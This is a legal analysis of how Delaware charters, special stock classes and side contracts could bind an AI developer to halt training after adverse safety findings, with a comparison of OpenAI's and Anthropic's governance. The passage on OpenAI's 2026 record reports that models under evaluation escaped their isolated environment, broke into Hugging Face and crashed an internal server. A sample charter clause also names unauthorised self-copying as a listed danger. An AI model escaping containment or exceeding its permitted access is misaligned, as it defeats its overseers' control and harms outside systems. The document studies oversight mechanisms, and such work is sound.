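Laster's most far-reaching inference is that a charter can change what directors' fiduciary duties require. In 2024 he had struck down the directors' promise to recommend Ken Moelis's candidates because it conflicted with their duty of honesty. But the Supreme Court accepted that the charter could have contained the same requirement, and Laster saw no other way to reconcile the two positions.

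Laster found a basis for this in section 141(a). Directors owe fiduciary duties because they have authority over the company, so a charter that reduces that authority also reduces the duties that come with it. He called this fiduciary tailoring.

A more traditional account, *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), gives charters less freedom. It states that a company may not eliminate or modify directors' fiduciary duties unless a Delaware statute authorises it, and that the statutes grant only limited authority, primarily in section 102(b)(7), which lets charters protect directors from some claims for damages. Laster could answer that section 141(a) is also a statute that authorises the change. That section allows others to exercise the board's powers and perform its duties, but it does not plainly allow a charter to excuse directors from telling stockholders what they really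 think.

The plain halt does not depend on the disputed part of this theory. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* explains that Delaware courts test a corporate act twice, first for legality and then for compliance with fiduciary duties. Suppose an adverse finding stands and the directors honestly believe that a $1 billion training run would be good for the company. If the halt is in the charter, the run fails the first test regardless of their belief. The directors do not breach their duties by declining to do something they have no authority to do.

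Directors may decide in good faith to break a side contract. A valid charter clause has the advantage of removing that option. The directors still owe their duties in related decisions, so they must decide in good faith whether to challenge a faulty finding, how to use the idle computers and whether to propose a charter amendment.

Fiduciary tailoring would matter more if the developer wanted to control what the directors say, for example with a clause requiring them to recommend that stockholders vote against any repeal of the halt. Under Laster's reading, that clause could be valid. On the traditional view, it would force directors who had changed their minds to mislead the stockholders. The developer gains little from such a clause and would do better to leave it out.

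### How much weight the Goosehead reading deserves

LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive* (2026) calls the Goosehead opinion, which is more than 100 pages long, a "mini treatise" on the effects of the 2026 decision. The opinion is the most detailed judicial guide to what that decision means for charters, but one trial judge wrote it, and the Supreme Court is free to disagree.

Laster also heard a limited range of arguments, because both sides wanted him to approve the settlement and no stockholder objected. Nobody had a reason to defend the idea of core powers or to point out weaknesses in his account of fiduciary duties. The settlement also let the directors withhold support from the founders' candidates if their duties required it, so less depended on his account of the duty of honesty.

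The reading also relies largely on what the Supreme Court left out. The justices neither endorsed nor expressly rejected the core-powers argument. They also said they took no view on whether the terms were facially valid and, as Cooley notes, set no general standard for facial challenges. A later court could say that the pension fund lost because it argued its case poorly, and that the questions Strine left open in 2004 are still open.

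A fair reply is that the Supreme Court's conclusion about the charter was part of the reasoning that decided the case, even though the court expressed no view on the contract. It could not have found the terms voidable under its own test without accepting that there was a lawful way to adopt them. The fund had also put the core-powers argument directly to the justices, who ruled against it anyway. Laster's reading also goes against the caution he expressed in 2024, so he was not simply finding support for his earlier position.

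Laster is probably right that a charter can contain detailed vetoes like those in the Moelis agreement. His broader claims, that no core powers exist and that a charter can reshape the duty of honesty, are less certain. The Supreme Court did not need to accept them to decide that the fund had sued too late.

The developer's flat prohibition has support in the text of sections 141(a) and 102(b)(1), and in *Sterling* and *Jones Apparel*, all of which predate Goosehead. The trust's right to refuse consent depends more on the 2026 decisions, particularly if the trust wants to use it without owing duties to investors. If the developer wants both, it should draft them as separate clauses and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other. An investor who defeated the trust's veto would then still face the prohibition.

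## Whether a charter can adopt a side agreement by reference

The full terms of a training halt, including definitions, testing methods and deadlines, could run to dozens of pages. The developer might prefer to put them in an agreement with the safety trust and add one sentence to its charter making the board's powers "subject to" that agreement. The aim would be to give the agreement the charter's legal force while keeping it easy to revise.

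In July 2024, Laster held in the N-able case that a charter cannot adopt a private contract by reference. No earlier Delaware decision had addressed the question.

### The three "subject to" clauses at N-able

Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, which controlled SolarWinds, rewrote N-able's charter and bylaws before SolarWinds spun it off in 2021. They put most of their own rights in the stockholder agreement rather than in those documents. Three charter clauses, on board size, vacancies and the removal of directors, were "subject to" rights under that agreement.

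Brian Seavitt bought N-able shares in May 2022 and sued in March 2023. N-able argued that the words "subject to" had brought the agreement into the charter, so its restrictions satisfied section 141(a).

N-able's documents did not agree even on the number of directors:

- Under the charter, the two firms chose the number while they held at least 40% of the stock. After that, a majority of the directors in office would choose it.
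- The bylaws started with seven directors and let the board change the number.
- The stockholder agreement required eight, or more if the firms asked in writing.

Laster upheld the firms' power to choose the number while they held 40%, because the charter granted it. The bylaw was invalid because it contradicted the charter. The contractual rule was also invalid, because it could have an effect only after the firms fell below 40%, when the charter let the directors choose.

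### Why the reference failed

The most persuasive reason against adoption by reference is that the parties to a side agreement could change it, and so amend the charter, without a stockholder vote. The parties to N-able's agreement changed it in December 2021, five months after the spin-off, in ways that affected the firms' vetoes and their rights to nominate directors. If the agreement had been part of the charter, that change would have amended the charter too. In the worked example, the developer and the trust could raise the compute limit tenfold without a vote by the holders of the other 99 million shares.

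A reference to a fixed version, such as the agreement "as in effect on 1 March 2027", would avoid that problem, but it would still leave the full terms out of the publicly filed charter. N-able replied that public companies must file their important contracts and that stockholders can ask to inspect company records. Laster answered that private companies have no such filing duty. A stockholder would also have to suspect that an agreement existed before asking for it, and then keep asking in case it had changed.

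Laster gave another reason by comparing a charter to a statute. Delaware's legislature once created each company by a special act, and he regards issuing a charter as an exercise of state power even now. The legislature cannot let private parties write its laws, so in his view a charter cannot leave its terms to a private contract. N-able pointed out that Delaware's statute on limited liability companies relies on each company's operating agreement. Laster replied that the statute authorises those agreements without making them part of the statute.

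The comparison is less convincing than the point about amendments. Boards and stockholders already write and amend charters without asking the legislature, so the fact that private parties write the terms cannot be the whole problem. The stronger objection is that a contract lets some of them rewrite the charter without the others' agreement.

#### Outside facts and outside terms

N-able's main textual argument was that section 102(d) lets a charter depend on outside facts. The section mentions only facts, and Laster distinguished a fact, which is an event or circumstance, from a provision, which is a clause in a legal document.

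He explained the difference with two earlier cases. In one, Bumble's charter gave ten votes to each share held by a "principal stockholder", defined as a party to a particular outside contract. The identity of those parties was a fact, and the charter itself contained the voting formula.

*Bicoastal* (1991) helped N-able more. In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld preferred stock terms that barred the company from redeeming shares if doing so would violate any of its contracts. Laster reasoned that the clause depended on a single fact, whether redemption would breach a contract, and did not bring the contracts' terms into the charter.

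*Bicoastal* suggests a workaround. The developer's charter could forbid any training run that would breach the halt agreement, and whether a run would breach it is also a yes-or-no question. But the developer and the trust could change the answer by amending the agreement, or end the charter's ban by cancelling the agreement. A court might also treat a clause written to enforce a single agreement differently from one about the company's contracts in general. The workaround might be valid, but it would give the other stockholders little control over the halt.

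Facts and provisions can be hard to tell apart. Section 102(d) counts a determination by the company itself as a fact. A charter might therefore be able to use a compute limit that the developer announces each year, but not the same number taken from an amended contract. Laster accepted that some cases would be close.

### What remains of the N-able holding

Section 122(18) removed the main reason for using a "subject to" clause, because a qualifying stockholder agreement no longer needs a charter provision to be valid under section 141(a). But the section did not expand what a charter can adopt by reference. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds Charters Cannot Incorporate Private Agreements by Reference* concludes that the 2024 amendments leave the Court of Chancery's holding intact, and advises drafters to consider minimising references to outside documents. The holding still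 matters to a developer that wants its halt to have the legal rank of a charter provision, or that has promised the halt to an evaluator who owns no stock.

The best argument against the holding comes from the official synopsis of the 2024 act, in Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024). It says that stockholder agreements may contain certain provisions even if the charter does not set them out or mention them as "a fact ascertainable". This wording suggests that a charter could adopt contract terms by reference. Laster's opinion, issued eight days after the act, cites the synopsis on other points but does not discuss this one. Still, a synopsis is only evidence of what the legislature meant, and the act did not change section 102(d).

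The 2026 Moelis decision helps the halt agreement more than it helps the charter reference. The agreement is probably voidable at most, but it would survive only as a contract and would not have the charter's rank.

The "subject to" sentence is harder to defend. If it lets two parties rewrite the charter privately, an opponent can cite the mandatory amendment procedure in section 242 against it, and a court could therefore still treat the sentence as having no effect.

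In the Goosehead opinion of June 2026, Laster grouped N-able with Moelis and Wagner as rulings that had treated contractual limits on boards as void. He analyzed how the new test affects those rulings but did not revisit incorporation by reference. N-able's holding on that point therefore remains the best guide for drafters, although it comes from a trial court and the Supreme Court could reject it.

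### When the charter and a side contract disagree

Since the halt agreement remains a separate document, it could conflict with the charter. Under a condition in section 122(18), a term in a stockholder agreement is unenforceable against the company to the extent that it is "contrary to the certificate of incorporation". A term is also unenforceable if it would be unlawful in a charter, with an exception for some terms on where to bring lawsuits.

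N-able's rule on removing directors shows how a term can be unlawful even in a charter. While the two firms held at least 30% of the voting power, the charter let them remove directors by their own vote. Laster struck this down because the DGCL requires a majority of the voting shares to remove a director. So a contract could not give the safety trust, with 1% of the votes, the power to remove directors who approve a run during a halt. The halt itself probably passes this part of the proviso, because a charter can probably contain it.

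A contract term can also differ from the charter without contradicting it. If the charter bans training runs above one compute limit and the contract sets a lower one, the developer can obey both by keeping to the lower limit.

Under section 122(18), a restriction does not contradict the charter merely because the charter "authorizes or empowers" the board to take the restricted action. Without this rule, a charter that simply repeated section 141(a), as N-able's did, could defeat almost any contractual halt.

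The table applies these rules to the developer's agreement with the trust, assuming the agreement meets the other requirements of section 122(18). It covers a flat halt, which bans large runs while an adverse finding stands, and a consent right, which lets the trust decide on each run.

| The developer's charter | Flat halt | Consent right |
|---|---|---|
| Does not mention training | Enforceable | Enforceable |
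| Gives the board "sole power over research" | Probably enforceable | Uncertain |
| Denies the company power to make contracts that limit research | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |

The silent charter is the easiest case, because section 122(18) applies unless the charter limits it.

A charter that gives the board sole power over research is harder to classify, because "sole" both empowers the board and excludes everyone else. The statute clearly prevents the grant of power from defeating the contract, but it does not address exclusivity. N-able's charter raised the same problem because it let the directors "exclusively" set the board's size once the firms fell below 40%. Laster called it "interesting to ponder" whether that wording was specific enough to override section 122(18), but he left the question open because the new law did not apply to the case.

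The trust has a good argument for the flat halt. The board used its sole power when it approved the agreement, and nobody else decides which research to do. The synopsis also supports the trust by stating that even a specific grant of power to the board does not prevent a contract from restricting that power. An investor could reply that the evaluator effectively shares the board's power, but reporting on a model is different from choosing a research programme.

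The word "sole" is a bigger obstacle to a consent right than to a flat halt, since a consent right gives the trust a direct role in a decision that the charter reserves to the board. The statute also leaves some doubt, because the sentence that protects contracts from general grants of board power mentions a "restriction, prohibition or covenant" but not a consent requirement. The synopsis does include consent requirements, and a court could easily treat one as a restriction. But a trust that wants certainty should ask for the flat halt or ask the developer to remove "sole" from the charter.

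An express bar defeats both versions, but other promises in the agreement, such as a promise to give the evaluator access to new models, could remain in force. The parties might dispute whether "research" includes training a commercial product, so a company that wants to prevent contractual halts should mention training explicitly.

The trust can check for a bar by reading the public charter before it signs. That may not be enough, because the proviso has no exception for earlier contracts, so a bar that the company adds later could also defeat the halt.

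### Moving the halt's terms into the charter

Suppose the developer's lawyers draft this charter clause:

> The powers of the Board of Directors over research are subject to the Halt Agreement between the Corporation and the Safety Trust, as amended from time to time.

The clause does not state what the company must stop doing, or when. It also lets the two parties change the answer without a stockholder vote. Under the N-able ruling, it would have no effect. A replacement could read:

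> (a) While an Adverse Finding stands, the Corporation shall not start or continue a Training Run that has used, or is planned to use, more than 10²⁷ operations. The directors have no power to authorise such a run. (b) An Adverse Finding is a written report from the Evaluator stating that the Corporation's latest model has a Listed Ability and that its safeguards are inadequate. It stands from the day the Corporation receives it until the Evaluator withdraws it in writing. (c) A Listed Ability is a model's ability to give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, or to copy itself to outside computers without permission. Safeguards are inadequate if the Evaluator's testers can get the model to demonstrate a Listed Ability despite them. (d) A Training Run is all the computation used to create or change one model, wherever it takes place. (e) The Evaluator is [full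 legal name]. (f) No agreement outside this certificate changes this Article.

The charter now contains the prohibition, its trigger and its definitions, so anyone who reads the filed charter can see what the developer has given up. Only the evaluator's report comes from outside. It is an event, and paragraphs (a) and (b) state its effect, as section 102(d) requires.

Writing the limit into the charter makes it less flexible, because the developer would need a charter amendment to raise it if 10²⁷ operations became an ordinary amount of compute. The developer could reduce that problem by writing a formula into paragraph (a), such as one that doubles the limit every January. Like Bumble's voting formula, it would be part of the charter and would not depend on a later agreement between the parties.

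The halt agreement can still cover practical matters such as the testing timetable, the evaluator's fees and confidentiality, but the lawyers should check it against the charter. If the agreement gave the developer thirty days to wind down a run after an adverse finding, it would conflict with paragraph (a), and the developer would still have to stop the run immediately.

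## Charter duties and special stock at OpenAI and Anthropic

A charter can influence training decisions without forbidding any run. It can create a special class of stock whose holder chooses directors or must consent to certain decisions, and it can specify what directors should consider. OpenAI and Anthropic, both Delaware public benefit corporations, have used these methods to protect their stated missions from commercial pressure.

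### Attaching a veto to stock

Section 151(a) of the DGCL lets a company issue several classes of stock and give each its own voting powers and other "special rights". The charter has to state those rights or authorise the board to set them when it issues the stock. A holder can have these rights without a large investment. In *Lehrman v. Cohen*, the stock that resolved the deadlock at Giant Food had a vote but almost no financial value.

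The developer in the worked example could give the safety trust a single Class S share and put this term in its charter:

> While an Adverse Finding stands, the Corporation shall not start or continue a Training Run of more than 10²⁷ operations without the prior written consent of the holder of the Class S share.

The trust could then block a run despite having only 1% of the ordinary votes. The board and the holders of more than 50 million shares would have to approve the new class, unless the charter already authorised blank check stock.

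In his 2024 Moelis and Wagner opinions, Laster accepted that a company could attach vetoes to stock, but he doubted that stock could carry affirmative commands to the board. A veto resembles the class votes that the DGCL already requires for some decisions, whereas a command can force directors to take a step they think harmful. In its 2026 Moelis decision, the Supreme Court weakened this doubt by accepting that a charter could have required the company to recommend Ken Moelis's candidates. But the court was deciding whether the lawsuit came too late, so a cautious drafter would still write each right as a veto.

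A halt fits this form well because the trust only has to refuse consent. A court might not enforce a right to make the company devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research, because the trust would be ordering the company to act.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and now runs its business through OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company and held 26% of its equity when they completed a restructuring in October 2025. Both organizations have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

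The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, both set conditions before agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general hired Moelis & Company, the bank from the litigation, as a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The California Attorney General (2025) recorded California's conditions in a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit. Under it, the company's charter has a provision "consistent with Section 141(a)" that requires its directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), signed by a former OpenAI employee and several advocacy lawyers, cites Article III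 of the filed charter for this rule.

The rule therefore has the legal status of a charter provision, but a stockholder could still challenge it. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, but OpenAI's rule excludes those financial interests from safety decisions. The reference to section 141(a) suggests a defence similar to Laster's fiduciary tailoring, though the traditional view of fiduciary duties is less favourable to the rule.

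Even if the rule is valid, it limits which reasons the directors may consider but leaves the decision to them. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model has dangerous abilities while a $1 billion training run is under way. The rule bars the directors from considering the revenue OpenAI would lose by stopping. They could still conclude that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI before a less careful rival does, and continue the run. A director who mainly wants the revenue could give the same explanation, so a breach would be hard to prove.

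The rule's scope is also uncertain. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. OpenAI might include a decision to start a large training run, or it might treat that decision as ordinary research planning until someone raises a specific danger.

### The Foundation's Class N stock

The Foundation also holds a special class of stock called Class N. While it does, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

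- change its governance guidelines
- change the charter article that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that can vote for directors, with some exceptions
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

The list does not include training or releasing a model. If the Foundation objected to a training run, its Class N stock would let it replace the directors but not veto the run.

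Stockholders other than the Foundation also have some influence over the board. Not For Private Gain reports that under the charter a two-thirds stockholder vote can remove directors, but the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, these other stockholders together held 74% of the equity. If votes followed those stakes, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required about nine-tenths of their votes. The Foundation could then have appointed the replacement.

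A more practical weakness is that almost the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI says it chose this arrangement "to avoid fragmented governance". Coordination is a reasonable aim, but the Foundation's directors would mostly have to discipline themselves. They owe duties to the mission as Foundation directors, but on the company's board they must also weigh investors' interests, except on safety matters.

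### The safety committee's power to halt releases

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having the power to order a halt. It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to and including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

This power has a different legal basis from the mission-only rule. The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, and the memorandum with California confirms it. The memorandum also requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

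| Power at OpenAI | Legal basis | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Charter, as the attorneys general required | Limits the directors' reasons if the run raises a safety issue |
| The Foundation appoints and removes directors | Class N stock, confirmed in the agreements with the attorneys general | Indirect |
| The Foundation approves mission changes, major sales and similar steps | Class N stock, confirmed in the agreements with the attorneys general | None |
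| The committee approves actions on safety and security | A contract that the agreement with California requires | Uncertain, because OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The committee halts releases | The nonprofit board's resolution, confirmed in the agreements with the attorneys general | None stated, because the power covers releases |

This is a side contract. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, section 122(18) could protect it if the company received something in return.

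The committee oversees "model development" as well as release, so its approval right may extend to training. An opponent of this reading could reply that the strongest measure in the memorandum is halting a release. Whether the right covers training could be crucial, because a model can cause harm inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it.

### OpenAI's record in 2026

Committee chair Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. It had caused other delays by requesting more information, and Kolter said nobody had resisted when it used its authority. This is good evidence that the committee's power over releases works in practice, although OpenAI has not disclosed why the committee wanted the delays.

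OpenAI faced a harder test that summer. On 21 July it disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later.

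The group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. That warning is fair, but the incident does not prove a breach, because the rule limits what directors consider and staff reportedly made the 27 June decision. The rule has little effect on decisions that never reach the directors. A clause stating that "the Corporation shall not" continue a run would apply to the whole company, whoever made the decision.

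OpenAI responded by giving the committee oversight of its investigation. It paused some training and evaluation work, and on 18 August it promised new safeguards and an updated safety policy. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. Not For Private Gain objected in September that OpenAI still had not updated the policy. The group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

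Two of OpenAI's promises do resemble a training halt, and the company made both outside its charter:

- Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, provides for stopping further development of a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous ability.
- The OpenAI Charter, the separate policy statement, promises to stop competing with a careful, value-aligned project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it.

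*Not For Private Gain* argues that the second promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally. This is slightly overstated, because a suitable contract could also bind it. The attorneys general made OpenAI adopt the policy statement as the principles for carrying out its mission, so dropping the promise could cause trouble with them. But the promise does not limit the directors' powers as a charter clause would.

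### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, its public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance this purpose with the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's status as a public benefit corporation as giving the board "legal latitude". Because Anthropic's directors can weigh the profit from a training run, they have more freedom on safety issues than OpenAI's rule gives its directors.

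Anthropic's main protection is control over who becomes a director. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds the company's only Class T share. The share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board but carries no other general votes and no right to profits. It has no expiry date, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In October, the trust had one empty seat and four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

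The seven founders have a separate source of power. They own a company that holds the single Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. These include the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. The share ends once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days. (Anthropic's Class N stock, despite its name, is nothing like OpenAI's. It goes mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, and normally has no vote.)

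#### Can the Trust stop a training run?

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes a Trust that can stop company decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the registration statement denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust may well have vetoes over changes to its own rights, but to stop a training run it would probably have to persuade or replace its directors.

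Even a right to choose most directors may not guarantee a majority in a particular vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), describes the board in early October, before the public offering. The Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant. The remaining directors could split three to three, and the chief executive could then break the tie. A safety trust with similar stock should keep its seats filled, or ask for a charter term that gives its remaining directors the missing director's vote.

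Critics also doubt that the Trust will use its power to slow the company down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that, according to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and some long-term stockholders could sue the trustees. It argues that those stockholders might sue if the trustees damaged the business but would have little reason to sue if the trustees allowed a profitable, unsafe project.

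The Trust has not yet faced a public conflict with the founders over training, so these criticisms are predictions. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Cornell professor Sarah Kreps, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

### Where the current charters are public

Anthropic's registration statement describes its stock and governance in detail. US securities rules require a company to attach its charter to such filings, so the charter should be among the 33 exhibits counted in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The agreement that governs the Trust was still private in early October, according to loops, so outsiders could not check how the Trust might be dissolved or restructured.

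OpenAI was reportedly still planning its public offering in September 2026. Its charter is on file with Delaware, and Not For Private Gain links to a copy. The committee's contract and the resolution defining its authority are not public, so readers of the charter cannot tell how far OpenAI's strongest safety power extends.

### The worked example under four designs

The developer could copy either company's approach, give the trust a veto, or require a halt outright. The designs differ most in what happens if no one acts after an adverse finding.

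| Charter term | When the adverse finding arrives | Who can let the run continue |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only safety | Training continues unless the directors stop it | The directors |
| The trust elects four of seven directors | Training continues unless the board stops it | Any four directors |
| The trust must consent to a large run | The run must stop | The trust |
| Flat halt | The run must stop | Nobody, until the evaluator withdraws the finding |

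Under the second design, one of the trust's four directors could side with the board's other three, and training would continue by four votes to three. The trust could replace that director, but the training run might finish first. The trust cannot tell its directors how to vote, since they owe duties to the company and all its stockholders.

People who choose directors can also come under pressure. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes such pressure to employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. A trust with a veto could face the same threats whenever it refused consent.

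Under a flat halt, the evaluator judges whether the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, but no one weighs those dangers against a $1 billion run or a rival's progress.

Discretion has an advantage when a danger is not on the draft halt's list, which covers help with biological weapons and unauthorised copying. If a model learned to disable power grids, the evaluator could not issue an adverse finding under the clause, whereas OpenAI's committee can halt a release even when the company's thresholds allow it. Discretion also helps when a finding is wrong, because a trust with a veto could consent to the training run while the evaluator corrected its mistake.

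The developer could combine the methods by using a flat halt for the listed dangers and requiring the trust's consent for large runs that raise other serious dangers. It could also let the trust elect one director, who would see the company's training plans and could ask whether a proposed run exceeded the limit, but could not stop a run alone.

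## How a halt can be amended, removed or avoided

A halt must still be in force when an adverse finding arrives, which may be years after the developer adopts it. By then the founders, investors or directors may want to be rid of it. They could repeal it, or leave it in place and train through a merged company, subsidiary or partner that it does not cover.

### Repealing a charter clause

Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, lets a company amend its charter in any respect, as long as the new text would be lawful in a newly filed charter. Repealing a halt in the charter is an amendment, so the board must first propose the repeal and declare it advisable, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it. If the directors refuse to propose the repeal, stockholders who want it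 have to replace them first.

Repeal takes a majority of all voting shares, including those whose holders don't vote. Laster (2024), in *Salama v. Simon*, pointed out that stockholders who oppose a proposal requiring such a majority "can simply do nothing". If the holders of only 80 million of the developer's 100 million shares vote, repeal needs more than 50 million votes, or over 62.5% of those cast.

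This rule helps protect a halt at a company with many passive small investors. It gives little protection in the worked example, because the founders and investors together hold 80 million votes and could delete the halt even if every employee and the trust voted against them.

#### Requiring an 85% vote

Section 102(b)(4) of the DGCL lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action. If the developer's charter required 85% of the voting shares to amend or repeal the halt, the founders and investors would be 5 million votes short. Even with the trust's 1 million votes, they would need support from the employees.

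An ordinary majority might try to delete the 85% requirement and then the halt. Section 242(b)(4) prevents this because changing a charter term that requires a greater vote takes that same greater vote, here 85%.

The DGCL does not require an 85% vote to adopt the 85% requirement itself. If the board proposed it, the founders and employees could adopt both the halt and the 85% requirement protecting it with their 54 million votes, even if every outside investor objected. Those investors could fairly complain that they had bought shares in a company whose course a majority could change. The developer would avoid this complaint by adopting both terms before raising outside money.

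A percentage threshold is also weak because the company can issue more shares. If the developer sold 33.4 million new shares to an investor who favoured training, the opponents of the halt would hold 113.4 million of 133.4 million votes, just over 85%. The board can do this without asking the stockholders if the charter already authorises the shares.

If the board needs to raise the authorised number of shares, section 242(d) makes that easier for shares listed on a stock exchange. The increase passes if more votes are cast for it than against it, unless the charter expressly requires otherwise. In *Salama*, Laster calculated that an increase could pass with the support of 25.1% of the shares, or fewer if some holders abstained. Under a 2026 act of the Delaware General Assembly, some common charter language about authorised shares no longer counts as an express requirement. A developer that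 relies on an 85% rule should therefore opt out of the section 242(d) voting rule in plain words.

#### Giving the trust a separate vote

New ordinary shares cannot dilute a class vote. If the trust holds the only Class S share, it casts the entire class vote, however many other shares the company sells.

Section 242(b)(2) gives a class its own vote on any amendment that would adversely change the class's powers or special rights. That vote would protect a right to refuse consent to training runs if the charter attached the right to the Class S share. It probably would not protect a flat halt, which restricts the company rather than giving any share a right. The charter should therefore require a separate Class S vote to repeal the halt, much as OpenAI's Class N stock protects the company's mission article.

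| Charter's rule for repeal | Votes needed | Can the founders and investors repeal with 80 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Default majority | More than 50 million | Yes |
| Two-thirds | About 66.7 million | Yes |
| 85% | 85 million | No, they need 5 million more |
| Majority plus Class S vote | More than 50 million, and the trust | Only if the trust agrees |
| Unanimity | 100 million | Only if every other holder agrees |

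The developer could also make it harder for the board to propose a repeal, because section 102(b)(4) allows a charter to require the votes of more directors. If all seven directors had to approve the proposal, a director elected by the trust could block it, although the trust could not tell that director how to vote.

### No charter is permanent

A clause forbidding any amendment of the halt would fail. In the Goosehead opinion, Laster wrote that charters "cannot be made unamendable" because section 242 always allows amendment, a merger can change a charter, and the state can change the DGCL, which forms part of every Delaware charter.

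A company can come close to making a halt permanent by requiring a unanimous vote or the consent of a particular class of stock to remove it, but it cannot stop the legislature from changing the law.

A nearly permanent halt is not always desirable, because the evaluator might close or a new training method might make the compute limit meaningless. Under a unanimity rule, the holder of a single share could stop the developer from fixing either problem. A Class S vote is better because the trust can agree to sensible repairs.

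The trust could also agree to a bad amendment, perhaps in return for a large donation. The developer can guard against that by requiring both the Class S vote and 85% of the voting shares. The employees could then block the amendment even if the trust agreed to it. But each of the three large groups could also block a useful update, since each holds more than 15 million shares.

### Changing or leaving a side contract

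All parties to a contract must agree to any amendment, unless the contract provides otherwise. The founders and investors therefore cannot directly remove a halt contract by stockholder vote, even with 80 million shares. In this respect, the contract is more durable than a charter clause under the default majority rule.

A contractual halt is less durable if the trust is willing to relax it, because the company and the trust could quickly amend the contract or waive the halt without a stockholder vote or a state filing. The founders set up the trust and may have influence over its trustees. To make a quiet waiver harder, the contract could require the evaluator's written consent to any change, or thirty days' notice to all stockholders.

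The company cannot release itself unless the contract provides an exit. Goosehead's settlement provides a wide one. Its board can override a veto on fiduciary grounds if it "reasonably" determines that this is necessary, though it normally has to give the founders' group notice and a hearing first. A similar term in a halt contract would let the directors resume training on their own judgment, although the trust could argue in court that their judgment was unreasonable.

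The 80 million votes still matter indirectly. The founders and investors could use them to elect directors who propose a charter ban on contracts that restrict training, and then to approve the ban. Under section 122(18), that later ban could defeat the halt.

The halt contract could require the trust's consent to any charter amendment that would defeat the contract. Laster noted in *Salama* that, since 2024, a company can promise a stockholder that it will obtain extra approvals before amending its charter. If the company filed the amendment without the trust's consent, a court would have to decide whether the new charter term overrode the promise. A charter provision requiring an 85% vote to adopt such an amendment would be safer.

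#### Expiry, and what happens if the trust sells

Investors' contractual rights often last only while the investors keep a minimum stake. At Goosehead, the rights lasted while the founders' group held at least 10% of the common stock, so the group could sell most of its shares without giving up control.

The safety trust has to be more careful, because it owns only 1%. If its contract lasted only while the trust held "at least 1%" of the shares, the halt would end as soon as the company issued one more share. A minimum of 500,000 shares would be safer. But if the company combined every ten shares into one, the trust's million shares would become 100,000, so the contract should adjust the minimum for such changes. Having no ownership condition would be simpler.

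The trust might then sell all its shares. Section 122(18) requires the other party to be a current or prospective stockholder, but it does not state that a promise ends when that party sells. The natural reading is that the trust must meet this requirement only when the company makes the promise. The trust could avoid a dispute over this by keeping a few shares. A buyer would get the stock but not the promise, unless the contract allowed the trust to transfer it.

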